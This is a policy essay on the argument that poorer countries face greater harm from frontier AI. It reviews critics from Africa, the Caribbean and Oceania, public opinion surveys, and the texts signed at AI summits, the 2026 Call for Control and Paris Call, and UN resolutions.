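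Third, these countries have influence because people there can modify open-weight models. Researchers built an early chatbot called Vicuna by training one of Meta's models on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated its answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. More careful tests found that such imitations copied the original's style better than its knowledge, though later methods improved real ability. India has many developers who could do this work, and by one count it supplied about 24% of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Abungu and colleagues want governments to require risk assessments from people who modify the most advanced models, and official approval before a high-risk model is released.

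This gives other countries a reason to want India's cooperation, because a dangerous model released there could harm people anywhere. It gives India less power over what OpenAI or Anthropic builds. The proposal also needs a competent regulator, which Abungu and colleagues admit many of these countries lack. They point out that India runs a capable tax authority, so it could probably build a capable AI regulator if it thought this important enough.

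The remaining claim is about international rules, which developing countries have successfully influenced before. At the 2015 Paris climate talks, India led demands that rich countries make the deepest emissions cuts, and the agreement asked developed countries to take the lead. In 2001, African and other developing countries won a World Trade Organization declaration that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Two years later, the organization's members let countries that could not make their own generic medicines import them.

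These successes are weaker evidence for frontier safety than they seem. In both cases, developing countries obtained looser obligations or more freedom for themselves. Under the argument from exposure, they would instead seek stricter obligations for companies in the United States and China. India also had leverage in climate negotiations that it doesn't have over AI, because it was one of the largest emitters and no agreement could work well without it.

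Abungu and colleagues recognised that these countries might instead use their influence to oppose limits on frontier AI. If their governments came to see highly capable AI as essential to development, they could press for weaker international rules, relax their own data and labour laws, and invite companies to train models there. Abungu and colleagues recommended including these countries in negotiations from the start and briefing their officials on the risks, since countries that had to fight to be included would distrust whatever the others proposed.

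## What do critics in developing countries say against the argument?

Critics in developing countries object that the safety agenda concentrates on the wrong harms and that people in other countries wrote it. They rarely deny that AI could do great harm in developing countries, and many agree that weak institutions would make the harm worse.

### Risks in the model and risks in its use

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, who serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people, act without human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise where people use the system. A credit-scoring program may deny market traders loans because they have no formal income records. An automated welfare system may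 cut off a family and give them nobody to appeal to. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause such harm, because the harm depends on the institutions and people around the model.

Some of these failures could kill people. Orembo cites the UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation has translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Frontier tests rarely catch such mistakes because they seldom include the affected languages.

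Orembo also argues that many safety measures work only where other institutions do. If a company publishes a report admitting that its model discriminates, a newspaper may cover it, a regulator may investigate and a court may award compensation. The same report may change nothing in a country without a strong press, regulator or courts.

Supporters of the argument from exposure can accept almost all of this. Deployment risk, as Orembo describes it, is largely what disaster researchers call vulnerability, and the argument already relies on poorer countries being more vulnerable. Orembo also calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate. A country can suffer from a model that nobody there has deployed, since someone abroad could use one to attack a hospital in Nairobi. Kenyan rules on deployment would not prevent that attack, so Kenya would still have reason to want frontier models tested.

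The objection is stronger as a criticism of the tests themselves. A government that relied on them would learn little about how an imported model behaves in its own clinics and welfare offices. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could staff one alone. Such an institute could check models for both dangerous abilities and mistakes in African languages. However, existing safety institutes often see unreleased models only because companies volunteer to show them, and companies might not offer an African institute the same access.

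### Harms that are already happening

Some critics go further and say that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) records Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori graduate student in Brisbane, making this case at an online event in February 2025. He asked "Safety for whom?" and called the AI safety movement a "technological theology" that chases undefined futures. Meanwhile, he said, data centres use as much energy a year as 50,000 homes and up to 6% of some districts' water, while Pacific nations face rising seas and water shortages. He was speaking about Oceania as a whole, though he lives in Australia, one of its two rich countries.

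Chinasa Okolo, who moderated the event, had made a milder version of the criticism a week earlier. In *A new writing series* (2025), she wrote that discussions of AI safety focus disproportionately on speculative existential risks and play down present harms to society.

Two other speakers gave the best reply, which is that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of present harms. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program said AI safety includes any current risk that could grow as systems improve. Her example was autonomous weapons in a region that already has a lot of violence, and Jam Kraprayoon's was Southeast Asia's scam centres. A government that prepared for either danger would also be dealing with a problem it has today.

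Iluobe and Selvan reach a similar conclusion and call the trade-off between safety and innovation "largely artificial". They argue that disinformation today can weaken the democratic oversight that a country will need when AI is more powerful. But a ministry with five AI specialists does have to choose what they work on, and a rough calculation shows what the choice might involve. Suppose a country of 50 million people faces a 1% chance, over ten years, of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 2% of its population:

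*expected deaths = 50 million × 2% × 1% = 10,000, or 1,000 a year*

AI systems already in use there probably kill far fewer people than that, though nobody counts the deaths. Suppose they kill 100 people a year and better regulation would halve that number. The five specialists would save 50 lives a year by working on regulation. If they instead lobbied for an international rule that would halve the pandemic risk, and made its adoption one percentage point more likely, they would save about five lives a year.

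The critics' case is therefore strongest on what a small country can influence, even if the future danger is larger. A coalition that raised the rule's chance of adoption by ten percentage points would match the 50 lives a year, even counting only lives in this country.

The claim that concern about future AI risks draws money away from present harms has less support than the claim that it draws attention away. Okolo cites no case in which a funder or government moved money this way. Donors who want to prevent global catastrophes might not have paid for welfare appeals in Nairobi otherwise. Officials' time is harder to replace than money, because many governments in developing countries have only a few people who understand AI.

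### An agenda written elsewhere

Craig Ramlal, a lecturer at the University of the West Indies who served on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI, told the Brookings audience that a global definition of AI safety should let each region adapt it. For the Caribbean, he wanted it to cover call-centre and tourism jobs, Creole languages, control over local data, and AI that works with little computing power. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that "AI safety" has no perfect Spanish translation and no clear meaning in Latin American policy. She said many of the region's AI initiatives draw on European law and few explain what companies would have to do. She made an exception for Brazil's bill, which followed three years of public discussion.

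These critics say the argument from exposure treats poorer countries as future victims whose support would be useful, when they should be writing the policy. Whoever decides which dangers matter most also influences the remedies. Testing models before release is the obvious remedy if the main danger is a pathogen, but a government more concerned about dependence on foreign companies may prefer to spend the money on its own computers.

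The speakers disagreed about whether every country should build its own data centres. Kraprayoon doubted it, since chips improve so quickly that many sites could be out of date when they open. He suggested mRNA vaccines as a possible model, because a few countries developed them and the rest of the world eventually received them. Ramlal answered that most governments won't let another country process sensitive national data. Kereopa-Yorke said that a country relying on foreign generative AI would let another power shape how its people see the world. Kraprayoon admitted that the vaccines could have reached poorer regions faster and more fairly, which weakens his comparison. He proposed keeping national security work separate and negotiating a right to use computers abroad for purposes such as medical research.

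The reply to the wider objection is that an argument can be right no matter who first made it. A virus would be just as dangerous in Trinidad even if all the research on it came from California. The argument's proponents also suggest ways for poorer countries to shape policy. Kraprayoon recalled the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members joined neither side in the Cold War. He thought Southeast Asian states could use a similar position between the United States and China to demand limits on the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, as well as a share of AI's benefits.

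That answers the charge that the argument can only treat poorer countries as victims. But their proposals may not change anything, since many of these countries have little role in the bodies that write the rules. Their officials may also have other priorities. Kraprayoon said the policymakers he heard from in Southeast Asia were mainly worried about missing out on AI, rather than about what AI might do.

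### What African governments put first

Iluobe and Selvan provide the most systematic evidence on the priorities of African governments. They examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, dating from 2023 to 2026. The material was too small and varied for automatic text analysis, so they read every document in full and classified it themselves. They rated each national strategy for its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how specific its plans were. They then sorted governments into three groups based on their speeches and statements.

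All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. They varied much more in how much attention they gave to safety.

| Attention to safety | National strategies and the African Union's |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

"Safety" here includes privacy, ethics and ordinary risk management, and most of the concerns in the documents were of this kind, so a government can receive a high rating without being worried about frontier AI. Nigeria's strategy, for example, sorts risks into categories and includes a formal way of assessing them. The documents neglect concentrated power and the other dangers that Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, such as AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Morocco went furthest in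 discussing the risks of advanced AI.

Judged by their speeches and statements, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda were "development champions", which say little about risk. Kenya, Morocco, South Africa and the African Union were "governance advocates", and Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda were in between. A government's strategy can differ from its leaders' speeches. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said this year, "Our slumber worries me more than AI," but the country's strategy gives safety a fair amount of space.

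The study is a good guide to what these governments say in public, but a weaker one to what they do. Iluobe and Selvan warn that governments often promise more in their strategies than they can carry out, and they had to leave out some material because of language. They relied on their own judgement for the ratings and don't report how often two readers agreed. Their categories also only partly fit the argument from exposure. They count cybercrime as a near-term risk, so a government worried about AI-assisted hacking would not appear concerned about structural risks. Neither category explicitly includes AI-assisted pandemics.

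One explanation for the pattern is that governments treat safety as a luxury, to be paid for after clinics and power stations. Iluobe and Selvan think this is incomplete because disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening. These harms are a good reason to regulate AI now, but they support Orembo's priorities at least as much as they support limits on frontier models. Iluobe and Selvan also suggest that technology companies influence which problems governments notice. Privacy violations and election fakes have identifiable victims, which puts political pressure on governments to act.

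### What people in richer and poorer countries think

People in developing countries are generally more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 25 countries early that year. Half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 19% of Indians, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences, since the lowest figure was 16%, in South Korea, which is a rich country.

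Other surveys have found a similar difference. About three in five people in emerging economies trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones, according to BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, the same research found that people in emerging economies were more likely to consider existing rules and safeguards adequate. This makes it harder to build public demand for stricter rules in those countries. In a poll of 15 countries by the research firm Public First, Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* links this optimism to hopes of economic growth and wider opportunity.

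People can be hopeful about AI and still consider it dangerous. Asking whether they are more concerned than excited measures the balance between the two, so a low figure may reflect large expected benefits more than small expected dangers. *Existential threats*, by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, describes a 2024 poll with separate questions about threats in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Across the five countries, 80% of respondents feared AI-driven cyberattacks and 65% wanted more international governance of AI. The samples were roughly equal in size, so even if every American respondent had agreed, about 75% of those in the other four countries would still have feared cyberattacks and about 56% would have wanted more governance.

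A survey of young adults suggests that rich and poor countries differ little in how seriously people take the dangers of AI. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) covered 33 countries and territories in mid-2025. The unweighted average share of Generation Z who called these dangers "very serious" was 27% in the 16 that the World Bank then classed as developing and 24% in the 17 high-income ones. The differences within each group were much larger, from 12% in Thailand to 40% in India and from 12% in Japan to 40% in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds optimism highest in Southeast Asia, yet 39% of Indonesia's Generation Z called the dangers "very serious" in the GlobeScan survey, almost the same share as in India and the United States.

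GlobeScan surveyed people online, so the young Indians and Kenyans in its sample are probably more urban and better educated than most people their age. Pew Research Center interviewed people in person in India, Kenya and Nigeria, which makes its samples more representative. It found that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Opinions based on so little information could change quickly after a serious incident.

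The word "AI" also makes these surveys hard to apply to frontier models, because many people will think of a translation app or a chatbot. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that 51% of people have confidence in AI built for specific tasks, and that confidence falls when people hear terms such as "super intelligence". The surveys give some evidence that people in developing countries would accept international rules on AI, but they don't show how much growth or access people would give up for those rules, or whether people expect their own country to suffer more than others.

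### Has anyone tested the argument on its audience?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the argument from exposure changes the views of officials or citizens in developing countries. Research on officials is scarce even in rich countries. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys of American local officials from 2022 and 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studied an audience at Harvard.

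The closest evidence is from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested campaign messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast AI could improve, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their wider survey research covered the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, so the results may not apply in Kenya or Indonesia.

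If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about the last of these reasons, the argument from exposure could be more persuasive than a general warning about extinction. A story about hackers emptying mobile-money accounts in Nairobi would mean more to a Kenyan than one about a machine takeover. But people might also resent foreigners telling them that their country is too weak to cope, just as some speakers at the Brookings event resented outsiders defining safety for them.

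A fairly simple experiment could test whether the claim that developing countries would suffer more persuades anyone who has already heard about the danger. Researchers could randomly divide Kenyan civil servants into three groups. One would read about a possible AI catastrophe, another would read the same text with evidence that Kenya would suffer more than richer countries, and a third would read about something else. All three would then say whether Kenya should support testing AI models before release, and whether it should support a limit that delayed access to new models by a year. The difference between the first two groups' answers would show the effect of the added evidence.

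## Has the argument won support at AI summits and in leaders' joint calls?

Several developing countries have signed international texts on frontier safety since 2023, but the argument from exposure was probably not their main reason. Rich countries have joined the most specific texts at a much higher rate than poor ones. The developing countries that explained their support mostly asked for access to testing and help with their defences. None of the texts required a significant sacrifice from governments, so the signatures don't show how much these countries would give up for frontier safety.

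### Signs of persuasion

Attending a summit is the weakest sign that a government accepts the argument. A minister may go because she fears an AI-assisted pandemic, wants to meet investors or sees that every neighbouring country is sending somebody. It means more if she says that her country would suffer more than richer ones. Agreed text is better evidence because diplomats negotiate it line by line, although a sentence that everyone can accept is often vague. A leader who signs the text takes public responsibility for it. The best evidence is that a government accepts some disadvantage, such as paying for a testing institute, waiting longer for a new model or keeping to its position after a powerful ally objects.

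Signing a non-binding declaration is much weaker evidence that a government accepts the argument than making a real sacrifice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance a government accepts the argument. Because signing commits them to little, 80% of governments that accept the argument would sign, but so would 60% of those that don't. Only 40% of governments that accept it would make a real sacrifice, but just 5% of the others would. A signature would then raise the chance that the government accepts the argument from 20% to 25%, while a sacrifice would raise it to about 67%.

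*after a signature: 1/4 × 80/60 = 1/3, or a 25% chance*

*after a real cost: 1/4 × 40/5 = 2, or a 67% chance*

The signature barely changes the estimate, while the cost more than triples it.

A government can support AI safety measures without believing that its own people are in more danger than anyone else's. It might want frontier models tested because AI agents broke into real systems in 2026. It might also hope to receive training and computers, or sign a statement because its main partners had signed.

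Comparing rich and poor countries is one way to separate these explanations. Incidents give both a reason to act, but the argument from exposure gives poorer countries an additional one. If poorer countries find that argument persuasive, they should, other things being equal, join at a higher rate than rich countries and mention unequal harm when they explain why. Other differences usually affect the rates too, since hosts choose whom to invite and a small foreign ministry may have nobody who follows AI.

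### Four summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 governments that attended signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union, according to Computer Weekly. Ten of the 28 are developing countries: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Britain chose the guests, so the list partly reflects which countries it considered important.

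The governments wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The UK government summarised the agreed dangers as intentional misuse and problems of control. The governments planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies, according to the part of the declaration that IT-Online reproduced. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, but they did not say that a catastrophe would do more harm where capacity is low.

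China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, called AI governance "a common task faced by humanity" and promised more dialogue on keeping the technology under human control, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks*. He also said countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI. China builds frontier models, so its support is weak evidence of how countries without them see the risks.

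At the second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024, leaders and ministers agreed separate texts. Only ten countries, all high-income, signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, along with the European Union. They called for cooperation "to bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries", according to the UK government.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement. Nine were developing countries. Mexico was a new signatory, but Brazil and China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign. The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley governments had been. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They also planned to work out thresholds for severe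 risk before the next summit.

India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed this statement, and their signatures are some of the best evidence that governments in poorer countries take catastrophic AI risk seriously. Signing doesn't show that they expect poorer countries to suffer most, however. A government could agree with everything in the statement about biological weapons and still expect its own country to suffer no more than Germany.

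The Paris summit of February 2025, co-chaired by France and India, was much larger. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Their first priority was to make AI more accessible to reduce digital divides. They praised the earlier summits' safety work but did not mention catastrophic harm or the planned thresholds. Narendra Modi said in his speech that governance also meant access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest.

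Developing countries were only partly responsible for the change. France set much of the agenda, and the United States wanted less talk of safety. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement. The clearest public objection that it neglected serious risks came from a rich country, Britain, which complained that it did not deal adequately with national security.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, backed a non-binding declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI. AI companies also voluntarily committed to share data on how people use their models and to measure how well the models perform in different languages. Abhishek Singh of the government's IndiaAI Mission called this "a huge achievement", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI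 Safety Research Network* (2026). Better tests in Hindi or Swahili could expose some dangerous failures, but neither commitment deals directly with pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Quintin Chou-Lambert, a UN official, said at the same event that more than 100 countries were now taking part in international discussions of AI. Attendance had therefore grown several times over since Bletchley, while the agreed texts contained less about catastrophe. These changes may be related, because a host that wants 80 governments to sign has to choose subjects that interest them all.

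### Kenya's place in the network of safety institutes

The leaders at Seoul also launched a network of government institutes that test advanced AI. The UK government said members would share information about models' abilities, limits and risks, track incidents and pool resources. Kenya was a member when the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in New Delhi that his country was still the only member from the Global South.

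Kenya's membership in the network is better evidence of support than a summit declaration, since Kenya has to provide officials to do the work. But membership still requires fairly little, and a country with few specialists could gain a lot from other members' test results. Kenya's alliance with the United States may also have helped bring it into the network. President William Ruto made a state visit to the United States in the same week as the Seoul summit, and President Joe Biden named Kenya a major non-NATO ally a month later. The United States then hosted the network's first meeting.

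Thigo's own remarks were mostly about exclusion and power. He said "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", a view that puts much of Europe on the same side as Kenya. He wanted AI safety to cover environmental damage, bias and misinformation as well as faults in the models. These concerns are closer to those of the critics in developing countries than to the argument from exposure.

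He was speaking at the launch of another body, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which he called "timely but also late". Its founders are research groups and civil society organisations, including ITS Rio in Brazil and, in India, Digital Futures Lab and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said AI is spreading quickly through hospitals, schools and courts in countries with weak institutions, so the possible harm is as immense as the possible benefit. She added that many of these countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon.

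This is very close to the claim that poorer countries are more vulnerable, but Aneja applied it to everyday uses of AI. The network planned five projects for its first year:

- tests of AI models in many languages
- a classification of the harms AI does to women
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, with a study of AI's effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

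Some of these projects could prevent deaths. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a woman whose waters have broken. In some local languages, the phrase for this literally means "thrown away water", and an AI system that misunderstood it could fail to recognise an emergency. But none of the projects addresses the catastrophes in the argument from exposure. Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras centre pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate.

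Singh accepted that frontier models pose risks and cited the international scientific report on them led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. He argued that besides naming the risks, countries need tools to measure them, and that few such tools exist for India's 22 official languages. His position is compatible with the argument from exposure, but he did not claim that a disaster would hit India harder than other countries.

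### Who signed the Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and the first signatories. The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's abilities pass certain thresholds.

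These proposals are much closer to frontier safety than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. The leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and asked governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. That should reassure people who put development first. But the leaders described a danger to everybody and did not say that poorer countries would suffer most.

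Twenty-two people signed at the launch. They represented 20 countries, because Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Reports soon gave other figures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because another had joined.

Five of the original 20 are developing countries. ACPE's copy of the World Bank list puts Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye in the upper-middle-income group and Kenya in the lower-middle-income group. That copy lacks the July 2026 changes, but these moved no country into the high-income group, so all five still count as developing. The five have about 3% of the developing world's people, and none is a low-income country.

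On the same list, 64 of the UN's 193 members are high-income. Fifteen of the 64 signed at the launch (23%), compared with five of the other 129 (4%). If the argument from exposure had been the main reason to sign, one would expect a higher rate among the other 129.

Norway and Finland may have approached their European partners first. The difference is still large outside Europe, where five of 28 high-income countries signed (18%), compared with four of about 120 developing countries (3%). But the hosts may also have better contacts in Canada and Singapore than in Malawi, so some governments that didn't sign may never have been asked.

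More countries joined over the next month. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that nine joined soon after the launch. By 22 October, 30 countries and the European Commission supported the Call, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026). Even if all ten newcomers were developing countries, only 12% of developing countries would have joined, about half the share of high-income countries that joined at the launch.

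Signing had few downsides for these governments. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times (2026). The main downside was the risk of annoying the United States. Two days before the launch, President Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

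That risk varied among the signatories. The United States had boycotted the November 2025 Johannesburg summit of the G20, a group of large economies, so South Africa had less goodwill in Washington to lose. Kenya had worked hard to keep good relations with the United States, so its signature is slightly better evidence of conviction.

### What the signatories wanted

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October to decide what to do next. According to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, leaders from 31 countries took part, and experts from interested countries were to continue the work.

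Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, proposed opening the network of safety institutes to every willing country, which would make Kenya less of an exception among its members. He also wanted countries to recognise one another's safety evaluations, so that a ministry in Ankara, for example, could rely on a British evaluation instead of repeating it at great expense. He offered to share Türkiye's own experience as well. Fidan argued that the world will trust AI only if all countries have the scientific capacity and the means to evaluate it. He thus treated unequal capacity as a problem of access and trust.

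Moldova came closest to describing itself as vulnerable. President Maia Sandu told the meeting that countries need to cooperate on access to tools and expertise to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate* reports that Moldova was in the middle of a large cyberattack, most likely assisted by AI. The attack was still going on five weeks after Moldova signed the Call, so it probably doesn't explain the signature, but it may well explain Sandu's request. A government could want such help without supporting any limit on frontier models.

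Moldova may also have supported the Call because of its ties to the European Union. It is a candidate for membership, and the head of the European Commission signed the Call. Kazakhstan has its own reason to want a role in international AI policy, since it created an AI ministry in 2025 and hopes to become a regional centre for the technology.

Kenya had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and belonged to the network of institutes before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents can't account for all of its interest in frontier safety. They may, however, have persuaded Ruto to back mandatory testing. South Africa did not attend Bletchley or sign at Seoul. During its G20 presidency in 2025, it set up a task force on AI and data governance that emphasized sustainable development. Ruto and President Cyril Ramaphosa could each have signed for the promised access to expertise as easily as for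 the warning about frontier models.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That reason would apply to any country, not just a rich one like Singapore. In October he proposed a trial in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines do. This might help poorer countries more than rich ones, because a government without its own testers would learn about dangerous faults from other countries' reports. It would also cost very little, which makes it unusually easy for them to support.

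### The large countries that stayed out

India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, which together have nearly a third of the developing world's people, did not sign the Call at its launch. All four had accepted at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and all but Brazil had signed the Seoul statement on weapons and loss of control. They are therefore unlikely to have stayed out because they think the danger is imaginary.

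They may have objected to the remedies. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments mainly agreed to study and discuss the risks, whereas the Call asks for mandatory testing and raises the possibility of an international body to verify compliance. India has a large software industry and could build more capable models of its own, so it might see such a body as a future restriction on its companies. Nigeria has no frontier developers to protect, but it might still worry that testing would delay the models its companies use.

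American pressure is another possibility, especially for India. It has joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, and is the only developing country reported to have received access to Mythos Preview. India could lose far more than Moldova would in a dispute with the United States over AI.

These explanations are guesses, and those that apply only to poor countries don't deserve much weight, because Britain, France and Japan also stayed out at first, although Britain had started the summits and France was about to launch its own call. A country may also prefer to negotiate about a new institution through the UN, where every member has a vote, rather than endorse a text that Norway and Finland wrote.

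### The Paris Call of November 2026

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 participants on 9 November 2026. They included the American treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, who attended in person or by video. Sierra Leone was the only developing country among the governments listed by ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. The meeting ended with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose signatories affirmed a shared interest in advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all".

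Six high-income countries signed the declaration, namely Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that ten AI companies also signed, but Google and Meta did not. Sierra Leone, the poorest country at the meeting, was not among the first signatories, although it had among the most to fear according to the argument from exposure. Japan and Britain also attended but were not among the first signatories.

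Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, did support the general aim, calling for stronger cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in governing it, according to the Office of the President of Sierra Leone's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*. No summit text since Seoul had clearly obtained support for frontier safety from the leader of a low-income country. His demand for a greater African voice also fits the view that the builders of frontier AI will not look after Africa's interests, but it does not depend on Africa suffering the most.

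The table compares the texts that deal directly with dangers from frontier models, so it omits the Paris declaration of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration. It uses the 2026 income classification throughout and does not count the European Union as a country.

| Text | Countries that signed | Developing countries among them | Approximate share of the developing world's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 10 | 57% |
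| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Seoul statement (ministers), 2024 | 27 | 9 | 35% |
| Call for Control, at its launch, 2026 | 20 | 5 | 3% |
| Paris Call, first signatories, 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The last column depends heavily on two governments, because China and India account for most of the Bletchley figure and India accounts for most of the Seoul ministers' figure. The number of developing countries was never large, and it has also fallen. Fewer developing countries have signed leaders' texts than signed the ministers' text at Seoul, perhaps because leaders' meetings tend to be smaller and harder to get into.

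The commitments in the Paris Call cover most of frontier safety. Signatories agreed to develop a common way of assessing models, especially for risks from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers agreed to report the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. Nobody has explained how to enforce any of this, and the French safety group CeSIA said that the Call lacks enforcement power, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* reports (Stanciuc, 2026).

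A ministry in Malawi could use the published results without signing anything, so Malawi has less reason to sign. But if it did not sign, it would have less influence over what the evaluators test. The signatories want to build on the work of the international network of safety institutes, where Kenya was the only developing country in February 2026. If nobody in the network tests whether a model's safeguards work in Chichewa, the published results will not cover it.

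Policymakers also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, which could matter even more to poorer countries. If criminals used an American model to empty the mobile-money accounts of a small African country, its government would currently have little hope of compensation from the developer. A clear liability rule could make developers pay for part of the recovery and give them a reason to consider losses abroad before they release a model. The governments that signed have not yet written such a rule, and the countries that would need it most had not signed the Call when it opened.

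## Has the argument changed what developing countries seek at the United Nations?

More governments than ever now raise AI at the UN, but the requests that developing countries back there have changed much less. In 2024 they wanted access to the technology, help building their own capacity and a say in the rules, and in November 2026 they were still asking for all three. The main change is in how the UN and Barbados justify these requests. They now present help for weaker countries as part of AI safety, arguing that those countries are the least able to cope when something goes wrong, and they combine it with a demand for independent checks on frontier models.

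### What governments asked for before 2026

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, with more than 120 co-sponsors. It called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, encouraged countries to test systems for risks, and asked for help so that poorer countries could share in the benefits. China led the second, in July, with more than 140 co-sponsors. It was mostly about capacity, such as training and technology sharing, but it also called for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries, in line with China's objections to American chip controls. Neither resolution was binding or focused on catastrophe. Many governments backed both, so their support doesn't show whether they cared more about safety or capacity.

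Speeches are more informative, because each government chooses what to put in its own. When the Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, Mozambique said that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened humanity's existence, and that advanced countries should share their expertise. Brazil preferred to hold the long-term discussion in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote, and Ecuador opposed weapons that choose their own targets. Three speeches aren't enough to show what some 130 developing countries want. But Mozambique spoke more than a year before the CIGI paper by Abungu and colleagues, so at least one low-income country was open to a treaty before the fullest version of the argument appeared.

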